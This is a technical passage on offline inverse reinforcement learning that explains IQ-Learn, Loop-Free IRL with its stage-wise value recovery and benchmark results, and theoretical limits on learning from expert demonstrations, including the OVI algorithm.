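The right-hand side needs no simulator or transition probabilities. It is the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's actions, so without further restrictions the method amounts to behavioural cloning. Many rewards fit equally well. At the last decision in L, the expert's log-probabilities are $-0.41$ for moving and $-1.10$ for staying. Adding $V(L)=1.095$ to each gives the true expected rewards, 0.69 and 0, but the log-probabilities themselves fit just as well as rewards, and they only restate the policy. IQ-Learn therefore adds a penalty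 on large rewards. The penalty depends on $V(s')$ as well as $Q(s,a)$, so the recorded next states now affect the result.

Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, had already fitted values without a model or simulator. Their simpler version makes the Q-function a weighted sum of features and finds the weights that make the expert's actions most likely. This problem is concave, so any local maximum is also a global one. Another version represents the reward separately. It uses the features at consecutive recorded steps to compute, once, how the reward weights determine the Q-function, and then fits the reward weights to the expert's actions. In tests that included blackjack, both versions did better than most of the methods that were given the dynamics. Both rely on the chosen features to extend the values to actions the expert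 did not take.

### Loop-Free IRL

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the recovery of values into stages and trains each network only once. The method is for continuous actions and starts from a diffusion policy, which generates an action by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. Training such a policy on demonstrations teaches it the score, $\nabla_a\log\pi_E(a|s)$, the direction in which to change an action to make it more typical of the expert.

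The first stage turns the score into a Q-function. The setting includes a reference policy $\mu$, which describes how the expert would act without any reward, and a temperature $\varepsilon$. In this setting $\log\pi_E=\log\mu+(Q-V)/\varepsilon$. Differentiating with respect to the action removes $V$, which depends only on the state:

$$\nabla_aQ(s,a)=\varepsilon\,\big(\nabla_a\log\pi_E(a|s)-\nabla_a\log\mu(a|s)\big).$$

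For example, suppose an expert's steering angles in some state are normally distributed with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1, $\mu$ is uniform and $\varepsilon=1$. The score is $-100(a-0.3)$, and integrating it gives $Q=-50(a-0.3)^2$ plus a constant. In a real task, a neural network learns a Q-function whose slope matches the score, and an extra term keeps the value of each expert action above those of nearby actions by a set margin.

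This stage also trains a second network to estimate $V(s)=\varepsilon\log\mathbb E_{a\sim\mu}[e^{Q(s,a)/\varepsilon}]$ from sampled actions. Training minimises the average of $e^z-z-1$, where $z=(Q-V)/\varepsilon$. The derivative of this average with respect to $V$ is zero exactly when $V$ satisfies the formula above.

The second stage deals with the constant in the steering example, which can differ from state to state. Chen and colleagues add an offset $b(s)$ to both $Q$ and $V$, and train it to keep the implied rewards small and make the value zero in states where the task has ended. They then fit $V$ again. The third stage computes $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$ for each recorded transition and trains a reward network to predict it.

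Changing the offset is a form of potential shaping, so the second stage selects one reward from a family of rewards that explain the same behaviour. In theory, this choice should affect the best policy only through the values given to final states. Yet removing the offset lowered performance on every kind of task. The offset probably helps by giving final states the right value and making the reward easier to optimise, rather than by revealing more about the expert.

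The table compares Chen and colleagues' method with eight others on mazes, a simulated kitchen, pushing a T-shaped block and turning a pen in a robot hand. Running times include training the diffusion policy. The last two columns give the correlation between the learned and true rewards.

| Task | Fastest other method (hours) | Loop-Free IRL (hours) | Speed-up | Best other correlation | Loop-Free IRL correlation |
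|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 1.38 | 0.43 | 3.2 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Medium maze | 2.65 | 1.07 | 2.5 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Large maze | 3.05 | 1.80 | 1.7 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Kitchen | 3.33 | 1.87 | 1.8 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Pushing a block | 1.57 | 0.62 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Turning a pen | 3.79 | 1.71 | 2.2 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The method was the fastest on every task, usually by a factor of two to three, and had the highest correlation on five of the six. Chen and colleagues attribute the speed to removing the loop rather than to working offline, because offline methods that kept the loop were much slower. However, a higher correlation does not always mean better behaviour. Policies trained on the learned reward reached the goal 98% of the time in the small maze, but only 39% in the medium maze and 31% in the large one.

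The results also depended on settings that a user without an environment would find hard to choose. Halving the margin around expert actions cut success in the small maze from 98% to 57%, and doubling it cut success to 61%. Changing the reference policy improved results on one simulated robot and worsened them on two others, and a user cannot tell from demonstrations alone which reference policy is right.

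Chen and colleagues call the method fully offline because training involves no interaction, but it uses more than the expert's recordings. The average that defines $V$ covers all the actions $\mu$ might choose, most of which the expert avoids, so the method also uses a second dataset. The paper describes this dataset only as trajectories collected from the reference policy. Sampling actions from $\mu$ at recorded states would be enough to fit $V$. But the later stages also use the next states in these trajectories, which can only come from an environment or a model of one, so someone must have run the reference policy beforehand.

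The method also outputs a reward, not a policy, so one complete policy search remains even after the loop is removed from reward learning. In the maze and kitchen tests, Chen and colleagues trained a new policy on the finished reward with soft actor-critic, which normally learns from fresh interaction.

### Actions the expert avoids

Expert recordings contain the outcomes of the expert's own actions and little else. A smooth Q-function can generalize to slightly different steering angles, but we can't use the data to check its value for a hard turn that no expert made. Lazzati and colleagues' bitter lesson was about the rewards a learner can infer from such data, and Viano and colleagues prove a related limit on the policies it can learn.

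The difficulty arises, for example, in a problem with three states. From the start, action $a$ leads to state A and action $b$ to state B. The correct action earns 1 in either state, so $a$ and $b$ are equally good for an agent that knows what to do next. The expert always goes to A. The learner knows that the expert's value function is one of two candidates, which differ only in whether left or right is the correct action in B.

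No demonstration reaches B, so the learner cannot tell the candidates apart. A policy computed from the values treats $a$ and $b$ alike, so it goes to B half the time and may have to guess there. It loses 1/4 on average in at least one of the two possible environments, however many demonstrations the learner has. Viano and colleagues prove this for a wide class of policies derived from value functions, including IQ-Learn's.

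Copying the expert's first action would solve this small problem, but not a version with a million start states in which the action that leads to A varies from one to the next. Values no longer help, because both actions are equally good in every start state. The learner knows which action the expert would take only in start states where it has seen the expert choose. Viano and colleagues prove that any offline method needs a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states divided by the permitted shortfall $\epsilon$, even with two decisions and two candidate value functions. More exactly, the number grows with the smaller of the number of states and the logarithm of the number of possible environments. Here that logarithm measures how many different policies the expert might have.

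The theorem concerns a learner that knows only a small set of candidate value functions. If it also has a small set of policies that contains the expert's, behavioural cloning can succeed from a modest number of recordings. The difficulty also disappears if the expert visits every relevant part of the state space, though Viano and colleagues do not consider this easy to meet. In their tests on four simple control tasks, cloning from 10 trajectories did well when the learner's network was as large as the expert's, and got worse as the learner's network shrank.

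Knowing the exact reward would not be enough either. Viano and colleagues construct two-step problems in which the learner knows the reward but not which actions lead to the rewarding states. The number of rounds the learner needs grows with the number of states, even if it can run policies and ask the expert what to do in every state it reaches.

Their positive result is an algorithm called OVI, which needs only a set of candidate value functions that includes the expert's. The number of expert answers it requires depends on the logarithm of the set's size, not on the number of states. OVI learns the first decision, runs the resulting policy to see which states it reaches, queries the expert for an action in each of them, and moves to the next decision. In the problem with a million start states, one answer from the expert in B is enough to identify the right value function.

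With a simulator but without the expert, the learner could find out which action leads to A from each start state and match the expert's visits by going there, but it would have to do this separately for every start state. It would not learn whether to go left or right, however often it ran the environment into B, because the simulator returns next states and not rewards.
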